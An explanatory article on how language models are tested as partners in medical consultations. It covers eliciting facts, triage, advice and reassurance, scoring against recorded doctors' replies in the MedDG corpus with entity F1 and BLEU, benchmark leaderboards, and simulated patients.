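# Evaluating language models as partners in medical consultations: asking, assessing, advising and reassuring

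## What a medical consultation requires of a language model

A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of human text. Many people now describe their symptoms to chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, much as they would to a doctor. The chatbots reply with questions, possible explanations, suggestions for tests and medicines, and some comfort. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement of a feature that connects the chatbot to medical records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It is hard to measure whether these people get good advice, because a consultation involves several tasks and a model can do some well and others badly.

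### Five tasks in one exchange

In an invented case, a man of 45 tells a chatbot that his stomach has hurt for a week and asks what he can take for it. Before naming a drug, the chatbot asks where the pain is, whether food changes it, whether he has vomited or passed black stools, and which medicines he already takes. He answers that he has a burning pain high in the belly that gets worse when he is hungry. He has not vomited, and his stools look normal. He has taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks for a sore knee.

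The first task is elicitation, which means getting relevant facts from a patient by asking questions. The ibuprofen matters most here, since it can damage the stomach lining. The man had not mentioned it because he thought of it as a treatment for his knee. The question about black stools checks for a red flag, a symptom or fact that suggests a dangerous condition and calls for prompt action. Black, tarry stools can mean that the stomach is bleeding.

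Next the chatbot assesses the disease and its urgency. It writes that ibuprofen has probably irritated the stomach lining or caused an ulcer, that acid reflux is also possible, and that gallstones are less likely. Doctors call such a ranked list of possible causes a differential diagnosis. The chatbot adds that he should see a doctor within a few days and does not need an emergency department tonight. This is triage advice, which covers how soon and where to seek care. It can recommend less urgent care than the case needs (under-triage) or more urgent care than it needs (over-triage). A model could correctly rank an ulcer as the most likely cause and still give bad triage advice, such as telling a man with a bleeding ulcer to wait until Monday.

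The third task is recommending examinations, and the chatbot suggests a breath test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers. The fourth is advising on medicines. The chatbot tells him to stop the ibuprofen, use paracetamol for the knee, and take omeprazole, which lowers stomach acid. Omeprazole can make the breath test miss the infection, so he should take the test before he starts the drug. A reply that recommended both without giving the order would mislead him, even if it contained all the right terms.

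Then he writes that his father died of stomach cancer, and asks whether this is how it starts. The fifth task is to reassure him. The chatbot answers that the ibuprofen makes a much more common cause likely, but that he should tell the doctor about his father because the family history raises his risk. It tells him to go to an emergency department at once if his stools turn black, if he vomits blood or if the pain becomes sudden and severe. Telling a patient which changes should make him seek care, and how soon, is called safety-netting. If the chatbot had simply told him not to worry before it knew about the stools or the father, it would have given false reassurance, which is comfort that the facts do not warrant.

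Suppose the chatbot had replied to his first message with "take omeprazole". The drug might have helped, but nothing he had written by then justified recommending it, and he would have kept taking the ibuprofen. Such advice is an unsupported recommendation, one that the facts gathered or the medical evidence do not sufficiently justify.

### Why an exam question tests less

Most tests of medical knowledge give the model the facts of the case. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a static test as one in which the model receives the full case at the start and gives a diagnosis in a single turn. Many static tests use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and *MedConsultBench* (2026) objects that they often reduce a complex clinical encounter to picking an option. In such an exam, the man with the stomach pain would appear as a short paragraph giving his age, the burning pain, the daily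 ibuprofen and the absence of bleeding, followed by five possible diagnoses. Somebody has already questioned him, removed the irrelevant details and put the rest into medical language, so the model only has to recognise the pattern.

An interactive test withholds some facts, so the facts the model has depend on the questions it asks. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes the task in the form used by an earlier benchmark, MediQ. The model starts with an incomplete case, asks follow-up questions, and decides when it has enough evidence to answer, all within a limited number of exchanges. If it never asks about medicines, it won't learn that the patient takes ibuprofen, and even excellent reasoning afterwards will be applied to the wrong case. An exam question can't expose this failure because it already lists the ibuprofen.

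The difference is larger with real patients. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Up, Doc?* that patients leave details out of a first message partly because they do not know which ones are important. Some patients try to supply the missing details themselves. Participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) tried to remember what clinicians usually ask (when a symptom began, how often it appears, how severe it feels) and used those questions as a checklist for their messages. This works for patients who have seen enough doctors to know the questions, but it makes the patient responsible for the first task of the consultation instead of the chatbot.

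Designers can decide in advance who asks the questions. *SymptomAI* (2026), which concerns a conversational agent for everyday symptoms, includes instructions for two arrangements. One lets the user describe symptoms and the model respond as it normally would. The other makes the model ask ten set questions, including one about risk factors such as family history or contact with people who have similar symptoms, and steer the user back to the list whenever the conversation drifts. A set list helps the model avoid missing the basics but leaves it less room to follow up on unexpected answers.

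The skill also includes knowing when to stop. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a model with incomplete evidence decide, ask or defer, so a confident answer based on too few facts counts as an avoidable choice. The paper also separates asking for facts about the patient from searching for medical knowledge, which are easy to confuse when a chatbot can look things up. A model can look up what ibuprofen does to the stomach, but that search won't reveal whether a particular patient takes it.

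How a test is scored also matters. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) criticizes existing evaluations for being largely static or looking only at the outcome. Under outcome scoring, a model that correctly guesses "ulcer" from the words "stomach pain" earns the same mark as one that found out that the patient takes ibuprofen and ruled out bleeding. The model that guesses will harm a patient whose stomach pain comes from a heart problem.

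### What people ask chatbots about their health

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments, 20% to help understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a request for triage advice. Use is lowest in the age group with the most illness, falling from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over.

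Another survey worded its question differently, so the two totals can't be compared to show a trend. West Health (2026) reported research with Gallup from late 2025, which found that one in four adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. Chatbot use for any purpose has clearly grown. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites a Pew report in which 49% of American adults said they had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

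Conversation logs record what people typed, so they don't depend, as surveys do, on what people remember and will admit to. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of Americans. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. Its share peaks around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are open. Under a broader definition that includes emotional support, 22% of the conversations concern health. About a quarter of those are questions about a symptom or condition, and a fifth are emotional support.

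Costa-Gomes, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions, while 40% sought general information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar pattern in 15,555 health conversations collected from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. General information was the most common topic in all four countries, and questions about symptoms and about living with a condition together made up roughly a third. Emotional wellbeing varied far more, from 1.8% of health conversations in Nigeria to 17.2% in Brazil. Both this study and the Rutgers panel rely on people who agreed to share their chats, so neither gives a national average.

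Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that some people probably phrase a personal worry as a general question, which affects what a model needs to ask. Somebody who asks what causes black stools may be curious or may have just seen some. The person typing is also not always the patient. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's, and researchers at Rutgers University found that American mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. A mother cannot feel her child's pain, so a model has to ask her about things she can see or measure.

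Whether a chatbot's advice supplements or replaces a doctor's also varies from place to place. More than half of the recent users in the West Health research turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that where doctors are scarce, the advice is more likely to replace professional care, and then nobody catches a mistake later.

Most of these conversations are very short. In the patient logs behind *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in healthcare, two thirds of messages asked about symptoms, yet 81.5% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Paruchuri and colleagues found the same in 55% of 11,000 health conversations from older public collections. The man with the stomach pain needed three messages. We can't tell from these counts whether the model failed to ask anything or the person left without answering. Either way, the first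 reply is often the only one, so it has to include both the model's questions and any urgent warning.

Longer use also looks different. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks. They used language models to weigh decisions about their care, communicate better with their clinicians and make sense of medical information, and also for companionship. Twenty-five diaries cannot show how common these uses are, but together with the Rutgers figures they are a good reason to count reassurance as a separate task.

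### How researchers test and score a consultation

Researchers can give a model part of a recorded conversation between a patient and a doctor and compare its next reply with the doctor's, as they do with the Chinese corpus MedDG. They can simulate a consultation, in which the model questions a stand-in for the patient and then gives advice. Or they can observe real people consulting a model.

The stand-in for a real patient is usually a simulated patient, a program (most often a second language model) that answers from a case file. It can also be a patient actor, a trained person who works from a script. Medical schools have long used patient actors in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move through timed stations, meeting an actor or performing a procedure at each, and examiners mark every student against the same criteria. To test a model this way, a researcher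 puts it in the student's place.

Most of the 286 articles in the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (64.3%) evaluated the chatbot's output, for instance its accuracy, safety or readability. Ninety-six articles dealt with people seeking health information and only ten with symptom assessment and self-care.

To grade free text, researchers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for judging a reply or a whole consultation. A rubric for the stomach case might award points for asking about black stools and deduct points for recommending more ibuprofen. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who develop health scenarios and rubrics. Because physicians' time is expensive, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to apply the rubric.

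Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for example, use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge ChatGPT's replies. The judge reads up to five exchanges of context and rates the latest reply from 1 to 7 on likelihood of harm, severity of harm and adequacy of safeguards. It then gives the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7, and the lowest-scoring reply sets the score for the conversation. In a second pass, the judge also sees what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations, because advice to fast, harmless for most adults, is dangerous for someone with an ulcer. They chose a judge from a different company so that no model would grade another from the same provider. They treat the scores as measures of risk, since no clinician assigned them and nobody checked what happened to the users.

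Comparison with a recorded doctor needs no judge, only counting. The unit is the medical entity, a normalised medical term such as a disease, symptom, medicine or examination; normalising means that "tummy ache" and "abdominal pain" count as the same thing. Precision is the share of entities in the model's reply that also occur in the doctor's reply. Recall is the share of the doctor's entities that the model's reply contains. Entity F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

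F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the doctor's recorded reply mentions gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), omeprazole, a breath test and black stools, and the model's reply mentions gastritis, omeprazole and gastroscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera). Two entities match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model therefore can't get a high score by listing every possible disease, because that would raise recall but greatly reduce precision. Mentioning gastroscopy lowers the model's precision whether or not the patient needs one, because the reply is compared only with what this doctor wrote.

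## The MedDG corpus and scoring against the doctor's next reply

Much of the research that compares a model's reply with a doctor's uses MedDG, a collection of typed consultations between Chinese patients and doctors about stomach and bowel complaints. It dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and researchers still run newer language models on it. Comparing replies this way is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it. The results are easy to misread, though, because a low score can mean a model gave bad advice or only that its advice differed from one doctor's.

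### Building the corpus

For *MedDG*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) collected more than 100,000 conversations from the gastroenterology department of Doctor Chunyu, a website where patients post a problem and a qualified doctor answers in a chat. They kept only conversations with 10 to 50 messages and no pictures or sound. That left 17,864 conversations with about 386,000 messages, or nearly 22 per conversation. They chose gastroenterology because its questions are common and varied, and because early advice depends less on examinations than in other specialties.

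The length filter probably removes some of the most urgent cases. If a patient reported black stools and the doctor sent him to an emergency department in the fourth message, the conversation would be too short to keep. The filter also makes MedDG unlike most chatbot use, where conversations often end after a single reply.

Liu and colleagues worked with medical experts to list 160 medical entities: 12 diseases, 62 symptoms, 62 medicines, 20 examinations and 4 attributes (duration, degree of pain, body part and risk factor). Symptoms make up 55% of the entities in the conversations, medicines 17%, diseases 14%, examinations 8% and attributes 6%.

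Eight annotators, each with more than a year's experience of consultations, labelled 1,000 conversations by hand. Two annotators labelled each conversation independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 when two people always agree, was between 0.948 and 0.976 for the different pairs. Such high agreement suggests that the list leaves little room for interpretation.

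Liu and colleagues used a program to label the rest. They wrote its text-matching rules from the 1,000 hand-labelled conversations, compared its labels with experts' labels on 2,000 messages, and corrected the rules, repeating the revision four times. The final version was 96.75% accurate on those messages. The average message contains only 0.56 entities, so many contain none and are easy to label. Accuracy may be lower on messages with many symptoms. All 1,000 hand-labelled conversations went into the test set, which keeps the program's mistakes out of the reference answers. But the same program also extracts the entities from a model's reply, so a model gets no credit for a symptom it describes in words that the rules don't cover.

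### Two tasks and two ways to count

Both MedDG tasks start from a conversation that stops just before one of the doctor's messages. In entity prediction, the model names the entities that the message will contain. The 2020 models computed a separate probability for each of the 160 entities and kept those above 0.5. In response generation, the model writes the message itself, and researchers score its wording with BLEU and its medical content with entity F1.

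BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how much of the model's wording also occurs in the reference, here the doctor's message. Let p₁ be the share of the reply's single words that occur there, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. In outline:

BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the doctor's. BLEU-1 uses p₁ alone, and for Chinese text researchers often count characters instead of words. Shared words are a poor guide to whether two medical replies mean the same thing. In English, for example, every word of "you should take ibuprofen" also appears in "you should not take ibuprofen". Two good questions about bleeding may share almost no words.

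Entity F1 ignores wording and compares two sets. Let M be the set of entities in the model's answer and D the set in the doctor's message. M ∩ D is the set of entities that occur in both, and vertical bars mean the number of entities in a set. Precision is then |M ∩ D| / |M| and recall is |M ∩ D| / |D|, and their harmonic mean simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × |M ∩ D| / (|M| + |D|)

To work it out by hand, double the number of matches and divide by the total number of entities on both sides.

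Liu and colleagues print parts of one test conversation. A 44-year-old woman writes that she has a dull pain to the upper right of her navel and a rumbling belly. The model predicts that the doctor will ask about duration, and he does, so F1 is 1. She answers that it has lasted more than a week, that an ultrasound scan the day before found nothing, and that she feels full after eating. The model now predicts reflux, heartburn, hiccups, nausea and abdominal pain. The doctor asks about nausea, vomiting, reflux, abdominal pain and diarrhoea. Three entities match, so F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.6. Heartburn and hiccups count as errors, although both are reasonable to ask about when a patient feels full after meals.

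At the sixth turn the patient asks what is wrong with her. The model predicts gastritis and gastroscope. The doctor writes that she may have enteritis (an inflamed bowel), gastritis or gastrointestinal dysfunction. One entity matches, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Gastroscope counts as an error, and would even if the doctor recommended a gastroscopy in his next message.

At this point, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested replied that she had gastritis and needed an abdominal ultrasound, although she had apparently had one that week. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues had given the models that wrote replies only the patient's latest message and the predicted entities, so this model's input did not mention the earlier scan. The ultrasound is a clear case of an unsupported recommendation, because the facts the patient gave count against it. But entity F1 deducts the same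 for the repeated ultrasound as for the gastroscopy, because the doctor mentioned neither.

Researchers can combine the scores of thousands of messages in two ways. Micro-averaging adds up all the counts before computing F1. Over the three turns above, the model predicted 8 entities, the doctor used 9 and 5 matched, so micro F1 is 10/17, or about 0.59. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each message and takes the mean, here of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which is about 0.67. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MedKP*, report both, on the grounds that micro-averaging alone can hide how a model does on short messages with few entities.

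### What the 2020 models scored

The first results on MedDG are out of date, but they show that scores vary with the type of entity being predicted. The best model at entity prediction was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model for analysing text, that had been trained further on MedDG. Its overall F1 was 29.81 out of 100. It scored 49.41 for attributes, 33.29 for diseases, 27.60 for examinations, 26.39 for symptoms and 21.35 for medicines.

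Liu and colleagues suggest that attributes are easier because doctors usually respond to a symptom by asking how long it has lasted and how bad it is. There are also only 4 attributes, compared with 62 medicines. Some of those medicines work in the same way, such as omeprazole and rabeprazole, which both reduce stomach acid and are among the four most frequent in the corpus. If the doctor writes one and the model writes the other, the model gets no credit. The low score for medicines therefore mixes dangerous mistakes with harmless substitutions, and the only way to separate them is to read the replies.

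For response generation, Liu and colleagues compared models that write new sentences with retrieval, a much simpler method. Retrieval searches the training conversations for a real doctor's sentence that covers all the predicted entities and as few others as possible, then sends it unchanged. Three of the project's annotators rated replies in 100 test conversations from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Expertise here means that the content is medically appropriate. HRED is a small neural network for dialogue, and MedDGBERT-GPT combines the BERT model above with a text generator.

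| Method | BLEU-1 | Entity F1 | Fluency | Relevance | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 23.08 | 17.39 | 4.23 | 4.18 | 4.29 |
| HRED | 38.66 | 16.58 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| HRED without predicted entities | 31.56 | 12.18 | 2.84 | 2.73 | 2.40 |
| MedDGBERT-GPT | 36.62 | 18.59 | 3.93 | 3.62 | 3.55 |
| MedDGBERT-GPT without predicted entities | 32.62 | 11.23 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 2.69 |

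Retrieval has the lowest BLEU-1 in the table but the best human ratings in every column. Liu and colleagues call the result surprising. They explain that doctors wrote the retrieved sentences, so they read well and make medical sense, but they rarely use the same words as the doctor in the test conversation. Agreement between the raters was only moderate (kappa 0.41 to 0.59), but retrieval scored more than a full point higher than HRED in expertise, a gap too wide for rater disagreement to explain.

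Entity F1 agrees with the annotators' ratings better than BLEU does. When the two generators received predicted entities, both their entity F1 and their ratings for expertise rose, so the score seems reasonable for comparing two versions of one system. It is a poor way to compare different kinds of system, because the annotators clearly preferred retrieval to MedDGBERT-GPT, though the two differ by about one point on entity F1.

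### Language models on the same task

Large language models have much more medical knowledge than the systems of 2020, but they often score worse on MedDG. In *Enhancing Medical Dialogue Generation through Knowledge Refinement and Dynamic Prompt Adjustment*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) report an entity F1 of 13.15 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 16.14 for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The higher score doesn't mean that GPT-2 is the better doctor, because a model trained on MedDG learns which questions the doctors on this website tend to ask next and that they ask them in a dozen words. GPT-4o had no such training and answered at length in its own style.

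Sun and colleagues built their own system, MedRef, on a Chinese language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training; large models have hundreds of billions). Before each reply, MedRef predicts which entities the doctor's message will mention and what kind of message it will be. It then adds these predictions to its instructions, along with related facts from a medical database and part of a similar conversation. Its entity F1 of 22.70 was the best in the comparison.

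BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 both measure how many words a reply shares with the doctor's, but they rank GPT-4o very differently. On BLEU-1 it came second only to MedRef, with 42.19 against 43.51. On ROUGE-1 the same replies scored 13.99 against MedRef's 30.07, close to the bottom of the table. Sun and colleagues argue that long answers in the style of a question-and-answer site overlap with the doctor's words often enough to inflate BLEU, while their extra content lowers entity F1.

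The *MedKP* experiments produced the same pattern. A language model without training on MedDG had the highest BLEU-4 (20.59) but a micro entity F1 of only 14.49. After training and with added medical knowledge, its BLEU-4 fell slightly to 19.64, while its entity F1 nearly doubled to 28.85. Wu and colleagues conclude that measures of text overlap are risky for evaluating medical replies. They also asked GPT-4 to judge 500 replies for invented patient information, on a scale where 0 means none. The trained system scored 1.03 and the untrained one 2.60. Unlike the usual scores, this check compares the reply with what the patient has said, so it could catch advice based on a symptom the patient never mentioned.

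Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same corpus. DFMed, an earlier system, has an entity F1 of 21.54 in the comparison by Sun and colleagues and 27.68 in *MedKP*. Part of the difference probably arises because the *MedKP* evaluation concentrates on replies that contain at least one medical entity.

MedDG is also included in larger test collections. CBLUE is a Chinese collection of medical language tasks, which *PromptCBLUE* (2023) rewrote as instructions and answers so that language models could attempt them. The Chinese medical model described in *MedGo* (2024) took first place on CBLUE but scored only 21.68 on MedDG, measured as the average of BLEU and an entity score. It scored 77.17 at finding medical terms in a text and 83.63 at identifying the purpose of a message in a consultation. Unlike writing the next message in a conversation, those two tasks have a fixed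 set of labels and one correct answer.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest current comparison, tested 95 language models on 87 tasks from 59 collections of real clinical text in nine languages. For MedDG, the model writes the doctor's next reply. The main score is the average of three ROUGE measures, which compare the model's reply with the doctor's by shared words, shared word pairs and the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. This score does not use the entity labels, which were the reason for building the corpus.

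The public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), covered 107 models after its update in April 2026. These are results for models that received instructions but no worked examples:

| Model | Average over all BRIDGE tasks | MedDG |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.74 | 13.81 |
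| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.84 | 19.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.25 | 19.08 |
| GPT-4o | 44.20 | 15.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.03 | 21.89 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 41.63 | 13.48 |

Gemma 4 31B ranks first on the whole leaderboard but near the bottom of this table on MedDG, where Gemini 2.0 Flash also scores higher than its successor. The *BRIDGE-OPEN Leaderboard* (2025), which covers only the freely available datasets, gives a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 19.71 and one with 235 billion 13.48. Larger models usually do better across BRIDGE as a whole, but on MedDG the ranking seems to depend more on the length and style of the replies. The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the table offers little evidence about newer ones, but there is no reason to expect that more medical skill would raise this score.

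Memorisation is unlikely to have inflated these results. MedDG has been public for years, so its test conversations could have been in the models' training text. Wu and colleagues checked the BRIDGE tasks by cutting off test items at five points and asking each model for the next five tokens (words or pieces of words). They suspected a leak when a model got all five tokens exactly right at three or more of those points, and they found no sign of one for most tasks. A model that had memorised the doctors' replies would also score far higher than 20.

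Mass General Brigham's announcement of BRIDGE, *Evaluating AI Performance for Everyday Patient Care*, contrasts a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8% on BRIDGE. DeepSeek-R1 got the exam score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got the BRIDGE score. The scores also measure different things, because an exam score is the share of answers that are correct, while the BRIDGE average combines such shares with ROUGE scores. A ROUGE score of 20 does not mean that a fifth of the replies were right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging different measures can introduce inconsistencies.

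Another Chinese benchmark, *MedBench* (2024), includes the task of writing a medical report from a conversation between doctor and patient. It scores answers to open questions by the share of required points they cover. Recommending an additional gastroscopy does not lower a model's score under this rule, which is fairer to the model in the example above. But recommending every available examination would not lower the score either, unless unnecessary advice were counted separately. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 11,909 errors by ten leading models on MedBench and found that omissions were the most common kind, at 39.7%.

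### Many next replies can be right

Liu and colleagues note that doctors can ask the same questions in different orders, and call this a typical feature of medical conversations. In their example, a doctor could ask about stomach ache before or after hiccups. Scoring against the doctor's next message still penalizes a model for using a different order. If the model asks about hiccups one turn early, it is marked wrong on that turn and marked as missing an entity on the next.

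A good doctor can score low when judged against another good doctor's reply. Suppose ten questions would be equally sensible at some point in a consultation, and two doctors each pick five at random. On average 2.5 of their questions will match, giving an entity F1 of 50 out of 100. If twenty questions are sensible, it drops to 25. Real doctors don't choose at random, so they would probably score higher against each other. But Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and the *MedKP* paper don't report what a second doctor would score on the same conversations. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether an entity F1 of 23 is poor or close to the best a competent doctor would achieve. Measuring it would require several doctors to answer the same messages, which is expensive, though a few hundred messages would be enough for a useful estimate.

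The recorded doctor can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues had medical postgraduates rate the real doctors' replies and the models' replies from 1 to 5. The doctors scored 3.95 for overall quality and 3.75 for the accuracy of their medical terms, and MedRef scored 3.79 and 3.68. A model that copied the doctors perfectly would have an entity F1 of 100, even though these raters found the doctors' replies good but flawed. MedDG also contains no later diagnoses, so a researcher cannot check whether the woman with the dull pain had gastritis.

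*MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a consultation that shows the problem with scoring against the doctor's reply. The collection is much larger than MedDG, with over a million Chinese consultations and 257,454 English ones, but it has no entity labels. In the English example, a woman of 39 reports mild, intermittent pain on the left side of her chest, along with a low blood count and low vitamin B12. The doctor asks whether she has heartburn and, in the same message, recommends a muscle relaxant, vitamin supplements and a change of diet. He also advises her to lose weight, although her message doesn't give her weight. If this were the reference reply, a model would earn marks for naming the muscle relaxant and lose them for first asking whether the pain comes on when she climbs stairs, which might point to her heart.

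Matching terms also doesn't measure how a reply uses them. In a MedDG conversation that Sun and colleagues reproduce, a 22-year-old woman with bright red blood in her stool tells the doctor she has never had haemorrhoids (swollen veins around the anus, a common cause of such bleeding). The doctor replies that haemorrhoids are a possible cause. DFMed asks whether she has haemorrhoids, even though she has just said she never had them. Its question still counts as a match because it contains the right entity. "Take omeprazole" and "stop taking omeprazole" would also score the same, since both name the same drug.

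### What a recorded conversation cannot test

In MedDG, the real doctor has asked all the earlier questions. When the woman with the dull pain asks what is wrong, the conversation already contains the facts he drew out of her. A good answer at this point shows that the model can use those facts, but not that it could have obtained them. If the model proposes a bad question, the next test item continues from the doctor's good one instead, so the mistake has no consequences. In an interactive test, a simulated patient answers only what the model asks, so bad questions limit what the model learns.

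MedDG also covers only one specialty, which Liu and colleagues chose partly because its early advice depends less on examinations. That makes it easy to be careless about examinations. Its disease list has only 12 entries, mostly stomach and bowel conditions. If a model warns that pain in the upper belly can come from a heart attack, the program will probably find no listed disease in the warning and give it no credit.

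KaMed, a later corpus from the same website, contains more than 63,000 conversations from over 100 hospital departments. The gap between models is much the same as on MedDG. Sun and colleagues report an entity F1 of 13.86 for GPT-4o and 21.96 for MedRef, so the low scores are not peculiar to gastroenterology. In KaMed, a fixed sentence replaces every picture and voice recording that patients sent. If a patient sent a picture of a rash, the model has to predict the doctor's reply without seeing it.

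Entity F1 can fail to reflect urgency. Later in the conversation about blood in her stool, the 22-year-old woman asks which hospital department she should go to. The doctor tells her to go straight to emergency surgery or to proctology, the department for diseases of the rectum and anus. MedRef's reply is only "Proctology department", which Sun and colleagues describe as relevant and informative. It leaves out the emergency option, which could mean a wait of several days for the patient. Hospital departments are not among the five kinds of entity in MedDG, so entity F1 is the same whether or not the reply includes that option.

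### Reassurance earns nothing

If the woman with the dull pain had asked whether she should be worried, a good doctor could have told her that a normal scan makes several serious causes less likely and that most pain of this kind passes. Only the scan and the pain in that answer are on the list of 160 entities, so the reassurance adds nothing to entity F1, however accurate and well judged it is.

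He and colleagues print a real exchange of this sort. A parent describes a baby's red, irritated eyes, and the doctor suspects an inflamed eyelid and prescribes an ointment. The parent asks whether it is severe. The doctor says it is not at present, suggests using the medicine for a few days, and asks to hear how it goes. This is probably the part the parent remembers, but most of it would be left out of a count of medical entities.

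The way researchers sort messages makes the problem worse. Before building MedDG, Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 conversations and marked everything that directly concerned symptoms, diagnosis, examinations or treatment. They classed 40.1% of the patients' sentences as redundant chit-chat. If a patient writes that she can't sleep for fear of cancer, her sentence could easily end up in that category because it doesn't describe a stomach symptom.

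Later papers label the purpose of each message by the doctor. Both *MedKP* and Sun and colleagues use the same seven dialogue acts: asking a question, giving information, naming a diagnosis, calling for a test, prescribing a medicine, advising on everyday precautions, and chitchat. None of these is reassurance, so "Don't worry, this is common" has to count as information or chitchat. *MedKP* also concentrates its evaluation on replies with at least one medical entity, so replies that only offer comfort are not scored.

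Sun and colleagues acknowledge that current systems provide emotional support only passively, and say that comfort must not compromise medical accuracy. Entity F1 does not reward active emotional support or penalize false reassurance. For example, a model loses no marks for telling a man who reports black stools that there is nothing to worry about.

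## Simulated patients, rubrics and model judges

To test whether a model can obtain the facts by itself, researchers replace the recorded conversation with a simulated patient who answers its questions. Each model then has a different conversation, so its replies can't be compared with recorded ones. Researchers must decide in advance what the patient knows, what he will reveal and what counts as a good consultation, and each of these choices affects the scores.

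### From case file to score

To turn the man with the stomach pain into a test case, a researcher writes a file of short facts, such as his age, the burning pain, the daily ibuprofen, the normal stools and his father's stomach cancer. The file also contains the reference diagnosis, an ulcer caused by ibuprofen, which the simulated patient never reveals.

The model sees only the patient's opening complaint, that his stomach has hurt for a week. If it asks whether he takes any medicines, the simulator looks for a matching fact, answers that he takes ibuprofen for his knee, and reveals nothing else.

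A turn is one question and its answer. The consultation ends when the model commits to a diagnosis or reaches a limit, often 10 or 20 turns. From the transcript and a list of the facts that came out, the researcher can work out what share of the important facts the model found, whether its diagnosis matches the file, and whether its advice was safe. A model that correctly guesses "ulcer" after two turns gets credit for the diagnosis but loses marks for the missing facts.

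The rule for when a simulated patient reveals facts largely determines how hard the test is. If the model asks, "Is there anything else I should know?", a talkative patient mentions the ibuprofen, and the model gets credit for a question that took no medical skill. A stricter patient asks what the model means, so the same model could do well with one patient and badly with the other.

### Free-form and state-aware patients

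The simplest simulated patient is a language model given the whole case file and told to play the patient. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Interactive Evaluation for Medical LLMs via Task-oriented Dialogue System* that the model may invent facts, refuse the role or reveal that it is an AI. Invented facts do the most damage, because if the model makes up a fever, the symptoms may no longer fit the disease in the file.

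In *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) noticed another weakness, which was that a doctor model could get more information out of the patient just by repeating vague questions. Their framework, AIE, therefore uses a "state-aware" patient, which classifies the doctor model's latest action before answering.

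The simulator classifies each message in up to three steps. It first decides whether the message is a question, a piece of advice, a request for a physical action (such as opening the mouth), an off-topic remark or the end of the consultation. If the message is a question or advice, the simulator decides whether it is specific or vague. If it is specific, the simulator searches the case file for an answer. Each outcome has a fixed response. If a question is vague, the patient asks for a more specific one. If a question is specific and the file contains an answer, the simulator copies out the relevant passage and a language model turns it into a spoken reply. The model isn't given the rest of the file at this step, so it can leak little else.

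Liao and colleagues tested their simulated patient on 4,000 questions built from 50 hospital cases, alongside plain GPT-4 and people acting the patient. It beat GPT-4 on all six of their measures, and its scores were steadier over a long conversation than the human actors' were. But the measures are mostly of whether the simulated patient follows the rules. For example, when the file has no answer to a question, a reply counts as honest if it contains a word from a list of negations. Real patients forget things, play down symptoms and misunderstand questions, but a simulator gets no credit on any of the six measures for doing the same.

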